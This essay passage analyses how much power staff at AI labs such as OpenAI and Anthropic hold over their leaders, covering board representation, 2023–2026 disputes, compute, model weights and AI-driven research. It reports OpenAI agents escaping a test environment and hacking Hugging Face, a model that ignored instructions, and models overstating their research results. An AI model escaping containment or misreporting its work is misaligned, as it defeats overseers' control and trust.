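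*Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, found that worker seats on German company boards had no clear effect on wages or profitability, and that companies with them invested more in equipment and buildings. Critics had expected workers with board seats to take a larger share of the profits, and investors to respond by investing less. In August 1994, Germany stopped requiring newly founded stock corporations to give workers a third of board seats, but kept the requirement for existing ones. The economists compared companies founded shortly before the change with those founded shortly after.

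Evidence from Finland bears more directly on whether people leave. In 1991, Finland gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation in management. The economist Albert Hirschman had argued that people who can complain effectively have less need to leave. But Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer found in *Voice at Work* (2021) that the Finnish law did not reduce voluntary departures. Productivity rose slightly, and managers and workers mostly described representation as a way to share information.

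*What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), a review of this research by Jäger, Shakked Noy and Schoefer, concludes that board seats have small effects, perhaps because the laws give workers little real authority. Workers in Germany and Finland also had other ways to be heard, such as unions. Staff at an American AI lab have fewer of these, so a board seat might matter more there. But the lab's researchers can also put far more pressure on a board by threatening to leave than most German workers can.

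### What staff own at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI labs give their staff many shares but few votes. Just after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of the new company, slightly more than the OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. That same month, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $500 billion.

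These shares give the staff no say in who sits on the board, which the Foundation still chooses. Microsoft has no say either, despite its larger stake. OpenAI's employees can profit from the company's growth, but to change a board decision they still have to persuade the board or threaten to leave.

At Anthropic, ordinary employees who own shares can vote on the directors whom the trust does not appoint, but the founders can outvote all the other shareholders combined. Anthropic has given control of this vote to a few of the people whose departure would hurt it most. That may make a conflict between the founders and other shareholders less likely, but it gives the other researchers no more influence over the founders.

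Neither lab could easily become a partnership. Anthropic's computing agreement with SpaceX alone costs $1.25 billion a month, which would be $250,000 a month for each partner if 5,000 employees had to pay for it. The theories of partnership also fit labs badly. Customers can try several AI models on their own work before choosing one, so they have less need for partners who vouch for the quality. Labs don't meet Hansmann's condition either, because their safety researchers, chip engineers and salespeople may disagree about what the lab is for. Employees also joined at different times, so some have made fortunes from their shares and others have not.

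### Whether staff would vote for growth

If OpenAI's staff had been able to vote in November 2023, they would almost certainly have removed the board, since nearly all of them had signed the letter demanding its resignation. They also had shares to sell. The Foundation and Anthropic's trust exist so that some directors can put the mission ahead of profit, and employees with large shareholdings might use their votes to prevent that. When Anthropic described its trust in 2023, it said a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Under a rule like that, the more shares employees hold, the more influence they have over whether the trust keeps its powers.

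However, large shareholdings affect votes less than one might expect. Suppose a researcher owns $10 million in shares, and the staff are voting on a safety delay that would reduce the shares' value by 10 percent. She loses $1 million if the delay passes. But if her ballot has one chance in 1,000 of deciding the result, voting for the delay costs her $1,000 on average. Even a mild concern about safety could outweigh that. By contrast, if she resigned in protest, she would certainly forfeit her unvested shares. Researchers' votes may therefore be a better guide to what they believe than their willingness to quit, though people who are unlikely to decide the result also have little reason to study the question carefully.

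A secret ballot would have another advantage over the letter that OpenAI's staff signed, because nobody would have to worry about being among the last to sign. A director elected by the staff could also warn a board before it acts. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly about Altman's dismissal, and such a director might have told him that they would. The Finnish evidence suggests that worker representatives are best at sharing information. But that director might also have warned Altman, and OpenAI's board already included three people who worked at the company.

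Giving shares away would not entirely remove the conflict of interest. Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth. A founder who keeps that pledge has less to gain personally from a higher share price, but may still want one so they can donate more.

The effect of giving staff votes would depend on how the votes were allocated and what they could decide. If votes followed shares, the earliest and richest employees would dominate. One vote per person would avoid that, but would give a recruiter as much say as the researcher who best understands a model's dangers. A lab could also let its staff block a release but not force one. Employees who saw a danger could then stop a release without resigning, and those who wanted faster growth could do little with their votes. The risk is that staff would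 use the veto to bargain over pay or to protect a popular chief executive.

A veto would also not help a board that wanted to delay a release against the wishes of its staff. The board could order the delay, but researchers who disagreed could take their skills to a faster-moving lab, much as a law partner who loses a vote can take her clients to another firm.

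## When staff pressure at AI labs has worked since 2023, and when it has failed

A researcher who disagrees with her lab's leaders can also stay and argue. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman called leaving an organization "exit" and complaining in order to change it "voice". Voice can be a question at a staff meeting or an open letter with a thousand signatures. Hirschman argued that managers take complaints more seriously from people who could leave. But he also warned that when leaving is easy, the people who care most about a problem are often the first to go, and managers then hear less about it. Loyalty can delay their exit, because loyal people complain for longer before they give up.

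Suppose ten researchers, each worth 4 to their lab, ask it to drop a plan. Each has a 30 percent chance of leaving if the lab refuses and a 10 percent chance if it agrees. Agreeing reduces the lab's expected loss by 10 × 4 × 0.2, or 8, so the lab should agree if the plan is worth less than that to it. Researchers who are certain to leave, or certain to stay, whatever the lab decides add nothing to this sum. Someone who has already resigned therefore has no threat left to make, although her resignation may convince the leaders that others would go too.

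In November 2023, OpenAI's staff made demands and backed them with a very credible threat to leave. In later disputes at AI labs, staff have mostly petitioned, donated money or resigned one at a time.

### Greg Brockman's second $25 million

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna were early supporters of Leading the Future, a super PAC that campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter regulation of AI. Super PACs are American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The group said the couple would give it $25 million in 2025 and the same amount in 2026. They never made the second payment, as Stan reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026).

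Some OpenAI employees saw the money as an attempt by their leaders to block regulation, and they raised it with the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, at a meeting in May 2026. On June 1, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, previewed a blog post on the subject for staff, according to *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). The post, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (OpenAI, 2026), described Brockman's support as personal and added that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Ten days later, Brockman told staff in a message that he felt "terrible" about the group becoming "so much of a distraction for people here" and that he had no plans to give more.

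Brockman's message is good evidence that his colleagues' unhappiness mattered to him. He also never announced the decision, which became public only when the New York Times reported it on September 30. If he had mainly wanted to improve his reputation with voters or politicians, he would have had good reason to announce it himself.

However, he had doubts of his own, and said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions. In February, the group told the Times to expect the second payment by the end of March, but it had not arrived by then, more than two months before his message. He may already have been having second thoughts, or staff may have complained earlier. Gold reports in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs* that Lehane sent employees a memo in February explaining that the company itself would not fund political groups.

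Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, puts more weight on a public backlash against AI and data centers, which had made the group an embarrassing ally. Some of the backlash came too late to explain Brockman's decision. About 100 Democratic campaign workers urged their party to refuse the group's money in September, three months after his message. The most striking protest by OpenAI's own staff also came too late. In July, a group of them said they would give more than $200,000 to a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. These protests could only have discouraged him from changing his mind again.

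OpenAI lost nothing by giving way, and Brockman saved $25 million. The decision also did limited damage to Leading the Future, which had received $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The group had campaigned against Alex Bores, a New York candidate for Congress who supported state AI safety laws, and he lost his primary in June. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that the biggest donors among OpenAI's employees had given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him.

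### OpenAI's support for state AI bills

OpenAI's policy on regulation also changed in 2026. In September, it endorsed four California bills, some of which it had previously declined to endorse. One would set up a process for approving independent organizations to assess AI risks, another would regulate AI auditors, a third would protect children who use companion chatbots, and the fourth would make companies that synthesize genes follow federal screening standards. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, attributed the change in policy to a recent jump in what AI models could do.

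OpenAI researchers and other staff told Curi (2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*) that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI has a lot of internal debate, but that its policy ultimately depends on what it sees in its own technology.

Both explanations could be true, since researchers are usually the first to see what a new model can do. If they changed their leaders' minds by telling them about it, they had what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, which comes from knowing more and does not require a threat to quit. The best evidence that such a threat also mattered is that an OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. This is one anonymous opinion, but investors have little reason to exaggerate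 the staff's power.

OpenAI had other reasons to change its position. In July 2026, its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts a large library of AI models. Legislators from both parties were already writing AI bills in many states, and OpenAI hired three more people to work on state policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026). People close to the labs told Curi that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it.

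The endorsements also required fairly little of OpenAI. The California legislature had already passed all four bills, so OpenAI could influence only whether the governor signed them. And a law that applies to every lab hurts OpenAI much less than delaying a model while its competitors carry on. Some people in Washington still thought the staff had won a great deal. One source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, though a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

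### "Pacing the Frontier" and the Pentagon

Employees at several labs have also tried to influence the government directly. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development. Of the signatories, 394 worked at OpenAI, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. That was about half as many as signed the 2023 ultimatum, although OpenAI had since grown from 770 employees to several thousand.

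The signers did not threaten to leave, and they asked for a slowdown that would also apply to their employers' competitors. Their leaders could therefore agree with them without giving up much. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman backed him. Later that month, several companies signed a voluntary safety accord that President Trump called "morally binding". By early December, Congress had not passed a law regulating frontier labs.

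It is harder to find anything the labs gave up because of the letter. OpenAI did cancel the launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September, but it had found that the model was unreliable and often ignored instructions, which would be a good reason to cancel even without the letter.

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused. Curi reports that Anthropic's researchers complicated the company's later attempts to reach a deal. They may have limited how far the company could compromise, but they did not have to reverse a decision, because its leaders wanted restrictions too.

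The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that a negotiator can gain from being unable to give way. Amodei could tell the Pentagon that his researchers would not accept certain terms, and the Pentagon might then have stopped asking for them. But the Pentagon had other options, and it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which a federal appeals court upheld in September 2026. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether the researchers prevented a deal that Anthropic's leaders wanted or gave them a convenient reason to refuse one.

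### The safety resignations of 2024

Staff who wanted OpenAI to change its priorities have had less success. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its Superalignment team studying how to control AI far more capable than people, both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities "until we reached a breaking point", Fortune (2024) reported. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI, so the two did not present a common demand.

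Altman and Brockman responded to Leike's criticism that weekend by publicly reaffirming their commitment to safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Later in May, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to advise the board on improvements. But Altman was one of its members, as Fortune (2024) pointed out, and Leike had accused the company's leaders of neglecting safety in favor of "shiny products". The committee has since gained explicit authority to halt a release. This is a more substantial change, but it came long after Leike had left and may have had other causes.

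OpenAI responded to the June 2024 open letter from Kokotajlo and others by pointing to its new committee and an anonymous "integrity hotline". It also said it was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The company gave an almost identical statement when Fortune (2024) reported in August on an exodus of AGI safety researchers.

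OpenAI made a clearer concession that spring over its exit agreements, when it told former employees they would keep their vested shares. But that complaint was about a specific contract, which had embarrassed the company publicly and was easy to change. Leike wanted different priorities for the whole company, which could have meant slower products and less revenue.

OpenAI could also keep using what the safety researchers had already discovered, including, according to Fortune, some of the best ways to control existing language models.

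Hirschman warned that exit can remove the people most likely to push for change, and at OpenAI the people most worried about safety were among the first to leave. Yet complaints about safety continued. OpenAI hired new safety researchers, and two years later hundreds of its employees signed "Pacing the Frontier". As a company grows, new critics can replace those who leave, as long as it keeps hiring people with similar concerns.

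Safety staff have continued to leave labs separately. Within about a week in February 2026, at least four senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI left or announced that they were leaving, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One of them, the Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, published a two-page letter. The departing staff worked for different companies and gave different reasons, so no employer faced a joint departure or a demand that it could meet.

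### Former staff against the restructuring

People who have left a lab can still use what they know to put pressure on it. In 2025, OpenAI was trying to free its business from its nonprofit's control, and had to finish by the end of the year to secure all of a $40 billion funding round. A group of former employees filed a court brief accusing the company of betraying the mission that had attracted them. Fortune reported that several of them also signed an open letter opposing the plan, along with other former researchers such as Scott Aaronson and Ryan Lowe.

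These former employees could not threaten to resign, but they were credible witnesses to what the nonprofit had promised, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had legal power over it. In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The restructuring went ahead that October. This was a partial success, because the former staff had wanted much stricter limits on the business.

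Elon Musk was also suing OpenAI over the same issue, and charities and other campaigners were lobbying the attorneys general. Even if the former employees' evidence made a difference, it did so by persuading officials who had formal control of their own. A retired researcher whom no competitor wanted to hire could influence a lab just as effectively in this way.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

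Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. When he resigned in September 2026, he wrote that AI labs were "gambling with our lives" by rushing to build systems that could improve themselves. Millions of people saw his posts, according to *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026). He argued that Anthropic was racing to be first because it believed it was the only responsible lab (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*).

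Several of Coxon's colleagues publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, but did not resign. A researcher may stay because she thinks a dangerous technology will be safer if people like her work on it. This is reasonable, but it weakens her threat to leave, since her employer can expect her to stay even after it rejects her advice.

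Coxon influenced politicians more visibly than he influenced Anthropic. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence, and Representative Lori Trahan urged Congress to act. Within days, Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Given the timing, the resignation may have prompted the executives' promises, but the Hugging Face attack could easily have led to both, since NPR reports that it contributed to Coxon's decision to leave.

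Some commentators thought the resignation might complicate Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public, but the sale went ahead in November. There is no public evidence that Anthropic slowed its own research because Coxon left. His request would have been extremely expensive to grant, and losing one member of a large research staff did the company comparatively little harm.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

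On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. One of them, Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team, had coined the term "pacing", which the July letter popularized. The other two, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

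The three gave different accounts, which *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports alongside the company's. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the attack. He said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR, and that a guard took his badge and walked him out. Wang said her alleged offense was opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to it for recruiting and had not removed that access when she asked. Balesni said managers told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. All three denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's latest models to the press.

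OpenAI denied that it had punished anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that the three had broken its rules more than once, and not only in their work with outside evaluators. It has not published the details, so nobody outside the company can check its account.

OpenAI's earlier tolerance of public criticism partly supports its account. On September 10, Balesni wrote publicly that AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. The next day, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Many other employees made similar statements and kept their jobs. But two of the three fired employees had been investigating one of the most embarrassing events in the company's history.

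In 2024, OpenAI had dismissed two other researchers with ties to its safety teams, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. These dismissals could mean that OpenAI gets rid of critics, or that it enforces confidentiality consistently. Safety researchers are also unusually likely to break confidentiality rules by accident, because their work often involves sharing sensitive findings with outsiders.

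In their letter to the company's safety committees, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep working with METR, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and set clear rules about what staff could share. A research leader at OpenAI replied in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. But as of October 9, OpenAI had not reversed the dismissals, and the three said their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

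OpenAI staff had reversed Altman's dismissal in 2023, when nearly all of them thought the company might collapse without him and Microsoft had offered every one of them a job. In 2026, few people's jobs or shares depended on Korbak, Balesni or Wang. The chief executive was on the same side as the people who had dismissed them, and no competitor had promised to hire anyone who walked out in protest.

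At least one other member of the safety team, David Robinson, left that week. Robinson, who had led the team's work on transparency, wrote in The Atlantic that AI labs needed layered safeguards like those at nuclear power plants. OpenAI responded that it was tightening the security of its research systems and working more with outside testers. Robinson's published reasons for leaving were about the company's pace and carelessness, so his resignation does not show that staff were ready to leave over the dismissals.

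### Whether staff power favors caution or growth

In 2023, OpenAI's staff restored a chief executive and saved a share sale. In 2026, many of them pressed for regulation. This doesn't necessarily mean they changed their minds. More than nine tenths of the staff signed the 2023 ultimatum, whereas Curi describes the 2026 campaigners as a small group of elite researchers. Employees also had less money at stake in the later requests. Losing Altman might have made their shares worthless, but an auditing law that covers every lab would hardly affect their value.

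Recruitment also affects what staff ask for. Pho and Waldron found that Anthropic's employees made political donations in line with their executives' views, while OpenAI's biggest employee donors opposed the company's president. A lab can expect pressure for caution if it hires people because they worry about AI, and pressure for speed if it hires people who want to build products quickly.

But researchers who want to go faster may have a better outside option, because they can threaten to join any lab that moves more quickly. A researcher who thinks every frontier lab is moving too fast has no competitor she would rather join, so she would probably have to leave for a job with much lower pay. Coxon had worked at two of the leading labs and criticized both. Some people do accept lower pay, and their departure hurts the lab wherever they go. Still, it is harder to convince a board that 500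 people will give up their careers than that they will accept better offers.

So far, the dismissal of Altman is the only high-stakes decision that current staff have clearly reversed. Reversing it favored growth, although many of the employees who signed the letter calling for his return had other motives. Staff demands for caution have coincided with a canceled donation, several endorsements and a new committee. The nonprofit's continued control of OpenAI mattered more than any of these, but state officials were largely responsible for it.

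### How much six disputes can show

The table compares the disputes in which people asked a lab's leaders to change something. It leaves out "Pacing the Frontier" and the Pentagon negotiations, where staff were mainly trying to influence the government.

| Dispute | Who objected | What they could threaten | Cost of giving way | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman's donation | Some OpenAI staff | Resigning, though nobody is known to have threatened it | None for OpenAI | He stopped giving |
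| State AI bills | OpenAI researchers and other staff | Resigning one at a time | Low, since the rules bind competitors too | OpenAI backed the bills |
| Safety teams, 2024 | Leike and others who left | Bad publicity | High | A committee, but no clear change in priorities |
| Restructuring, 2025 | Former staff | Testimony to courts and officials | High | It went ahead, but the nonprofit kept control |
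| Coxon's resignation | One researcher, with support from colleagues | Bad publicity | Very high | No known change at Anthropic |
| October dismissals | Three dismissed staff | Bad publicity | Unclear | The dismissals stood |

Leaders seem to give way when doing so is a minor concession. Reversing the October dismissals could count as a major concession, because OpenAI would have had to admit a mistake and weaken its rules on confidentiality. In that case, leaders gave way both times the concession was minor and none of the four times it was major. If the size of the concession made no difference, and leaders gave way in two of the six cases at random, the odds of this exact pattern would be 1 in 15. But rehiring three people could also count as a minor concession. There would then be three cases of each kind, and the odds of both successes involving minor concessions would be 1 in 5, which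 is only weak evidence that the size of the concession matters.

Even these odds overstate how well staff pressure works, because the cases are not independent. Five of the six happened at OpenAI, and several involve the same people and the same hacking incident. In both successes, management also had good reasons of its own to do what staff wanted.

The successes also involved people who still worked at the lab, while most of the failures involved people who had left or been dismissed. This fits Hirschman's view that the possibility of leaving is more useful than leaving. It could equally mean that people resign only after they have lost the argument, in which case their resignations would look ineffective however much influence they had before.

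These disputes do not test the claim that owners cannot sustain a decision their key people reject, because no large group showed that it was ready to leave together. They do show that staff can win small concessions without such a threat. Staff may also win larger ones that outsiders never hear about, since a chief executive who expects a revolt can drop a plan before announcing it.

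## Computing power, model weights and automated research as sources of owners' power

Staff at AI labs have mostly won small concessions, perhaps partly because they would leave so much behind by quitting. A researcher who resigns loses access to her lab's computing power, its model weights and the AI agents that now do some of her work. These assets give the lab's owners power over her only if she can't get something similar elsewhere. The table gives rough estimates for a large group that leaves a frontier lab together.

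| Asset | How the group could replace it | Likely delay | Who can refuse them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Rent it with a backer's money | Days if the backer has spare machines, otherwise months or years | Mostly cloud providers |
| Model weights | Train a new model | A year or more | The lab, unless it has licensed them to someone else |
| Data | Collect or buy it again | Months for public text, longer for records of how people use a product | The lab, for its own records |
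| Customers | Offer them a better product | Little, once the group has a product | Nobody |
| Brand | Build a new one | Years | The lab |

### Who controls the machines

Training one frontier model costs less than the industry's total spending suggests. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. The $2 billion that Thinking Machines Lab raised in July 2025 would pay for 14 such runs.

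But the final training run is only part of the cost. A lab also pays for many experiments to find out how to train the model, and then for running the finished model for its customers. Anthropic's monthly payment to SpaceX would cover about nine of these training runs. Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic disclosed plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing power (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand. A group of departing researchers would need far less at first, because it would have no customers to serve.

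Anthropic's board could lock departing researchers out of the machines the company rents from Google, Amazon and SpaceX. However, all three suppliers also build AI models, and the board could not stop one of them from offering the researchers other machines, as Microsoft did for OpenAI's staff in 2023. A supplier might still refuse, because if Anthropic collapsed, it could not pay for all the computing power it has promised to buy, and the supplier might lose more than it gained by taking in the researchers.

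Forlini reports that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centers. This would make its board less dependent on suppliers, but a competitor with spare machines could still hire its staff.

Owners of computing power lose less when a team leaves because they can easily put the machines to another use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes such a shift in August 2026, when the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. Within a week, the computing power researchers used for reinforcement learning, a type of training, fell by 59 percent for Astra models, but increased use for other models made up for about 85 percent of the decline.

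A lab that rents its machines is more exposed to staff departures, because it has to pay for the machines whether or not it has the staff to use them. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its bills continue. Like the rent and pensions in the law firm example, these bills don't shrink when staff leave.

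New chips also reach the market quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You). A well-funded group of former staff could therefore rent chips made after they resigned, but would have to compete for them with labs that order years ahead.

### How long model weights protect a lab

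Researchers who leave a lab without its model weights have no product to sell. They have to train a new model or start from one whose weights are public, which will usually be less capable than the one they left behind. Thinking Machines Lab took about 17 months to release its first large model, although it was well funded and had experienced founders. A lab that keeps the weights can go on selling its model even if everyone who built it has left.

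But its lead doesn't last. Suppose a lab is eight months ahead of its closest competitor when its researchers leave. If the lab makes no further progress, the competitor catches up in eight months, and customers then have little reason to stay. Training also gets cheaper. If the cost of reaching a given level of capability fell by a factor of four each year, the $140 million model would cost $35 million to match after one year and about $9 million after two.

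Weights therefore give a board time to hire new researchers, though perhaps less than a year in a fast-moving market. They would have helped OpenAI's directors less in 2023, because Microsoft had a license to use them. A board that relies on the weights for protection needs to be careful about who else may use them and to guard the file, since anyone who copies it can run the model.

The other assets give owners less protection. Departing researchers can collect public text again, though not the old lab's records of how people use its models. They would also lose the lab's brand, but a brand probably matters less to an AI lab than to an advertising agency, since customers can try a model before choosing it.

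### Whether progress comes from ideas or machines

Researchers carry ideas with them when they leave, so they have more power if progress depends more on ideas than on hardware. Kaplan writes that better algorithms, meaning better methods of building and training models, account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. This seems to favor researchers, but he also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

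The two claims are compatible because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. Most ideas fail, and a researcher usually has to run experiments to find out which ones work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes this with a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of progress = (research labor)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

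The formula gives a rough estimate of how a joint departure would affect a lab's pace. In the table, the original pace is 100, and the lab keeps all its computing power when people leave.

| Share of researchers who leave | Pace of the old lab | Pace of the leavers with a tenth of its computing power | Pace of the leavers with as much computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94 | 10 | 28 |
| 50% | 68 | 24 | 68 |
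| 90% | 28 | 33 | 94 |

If half the researchers leave and can get only a tenth as much computing power as the old lab, the lab still works almost three times as fast as they do. If nine tenths leave, they work faster than the lab even with a tenth of its computing power. With a backer like Microsoft, they could work nearly as fast as the lab did before they left.

The exponents are estimates. The formula also treats all researchers as equally good, but a lab that lost its best tenth would slow down by more than 6 percent. The table leaves out the old lab's head start from already having a trained model.

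Some ideas are also of little use without a lot of computing power. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Tom Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a model design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run but four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A group with little computing power would hardly benefit from knowing about this design. But if the group later found a rich backer, its members would already know that the design works at large scale, while a competitor that had tested it only in small runs might have rejected it.

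Anthropic evidently considers this kind of knowledge valuable to competitors. The nonprofit METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The people who produced those findings could presumably help a competitor much more than a few pages describing them.

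### How much of the research AI already does

Owners would depend much less on researchers if AI could do the research. Anthropic's business plan relies on AI building better AI, according to Mowshowitz, and the company expects to fall behind its competitors if that fails. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without anyone stepping in, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. From August to mid-October, the agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs models for users, according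 to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so some of the improvement may come from better delegation. A research project also consists of many tasks, and an agent with a 46 percent chance of completing each one unaided would complete five in a row only about 2 percent of the time.

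Anthropic instead measures the share of its research and development work in which Claude does most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. That share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Claude produced some of the ratings behind this figure, which is a reason for caution.

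Agents have done worse at coming up with new ideas. The research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the human method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of that method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, despite experiments that cost thousands of dollars. Both models also overstated their results, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) concludes that AI cannot yet automate AI research and development but will claim that it can.

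The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because Epoch AI picked a human method that had already succeeded, and many researchers also spend thousands of dollars on ideas that fail. But the models also did poorly in a different kind of test. In the two case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents did all the engineering for unpublished research projects, and the projects' original researchers rejected both results.

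In interviews, OpenAI staff attributed the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed to people, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained about the agents' research judgment. The Rundown AI reports that one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as in the past on clearly defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has doubled the pace of progress, and the company says it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's evidence shows Anthropic has already met it.

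Tadepalli thinks METR attributes too much of the speed-up to AI. Agents made each researcher more productive, which gave Anthropic a reason to buy more computing power for experiments. After allowing for this, he attributes less than half of the speed-up to AI. The disagreement makes little difference to the balance of power between owners and staff, since researchers who leave lose both the agents and the machines. It matters more for a lab that rents its machines, because the suppliers have more power over the lab if computing power explains more of the progress.

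### When automation gives researchers more power, and when it takes power away

Agents can replace researchers or complement them. In October, the average OpenAI researcher used agents for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers who use agents at this rate, and that an agent's workday is worth as much as a person's. If 90 researchers leave and the agents work just as well without them, the lab keeps 87 percent of its research labor. By the formula above, its pace falls only from 100 to 92. If agents are useless without a researcher to direct them, the lab also loses 90 percent of the agents' work, and its pace falls to 28.

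The present situation is somewhere in between. OpenAI found that in the first half of 2026, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. An agent's workday is also probably worth less than a person's, because the figure measures only how long agents run, not what they produce.

While agents still need direction, each researcher can become more powerful. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code and half deciding what to test and interpreting the results. If agents did all the coding instantly, she could spend all her time on the rest and complete twice as many projects. She couldn't exceed that limit because the work that agents can't speed up becomes a bottleneck, as Thomas Kwa of METR points out. If she resigned, the lab would lose as much research as two people used to produce.

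This gives her power only if few other people can do the work that remains. If thousands of engineers could direct the agents equally well, the lab could quickly replace her. So the researchers who gain power are those whose work is hard to automate and hard to hire for, such as deciding which ideas deserve an expensive training run. OpenAI reports that high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of what its agents produce.

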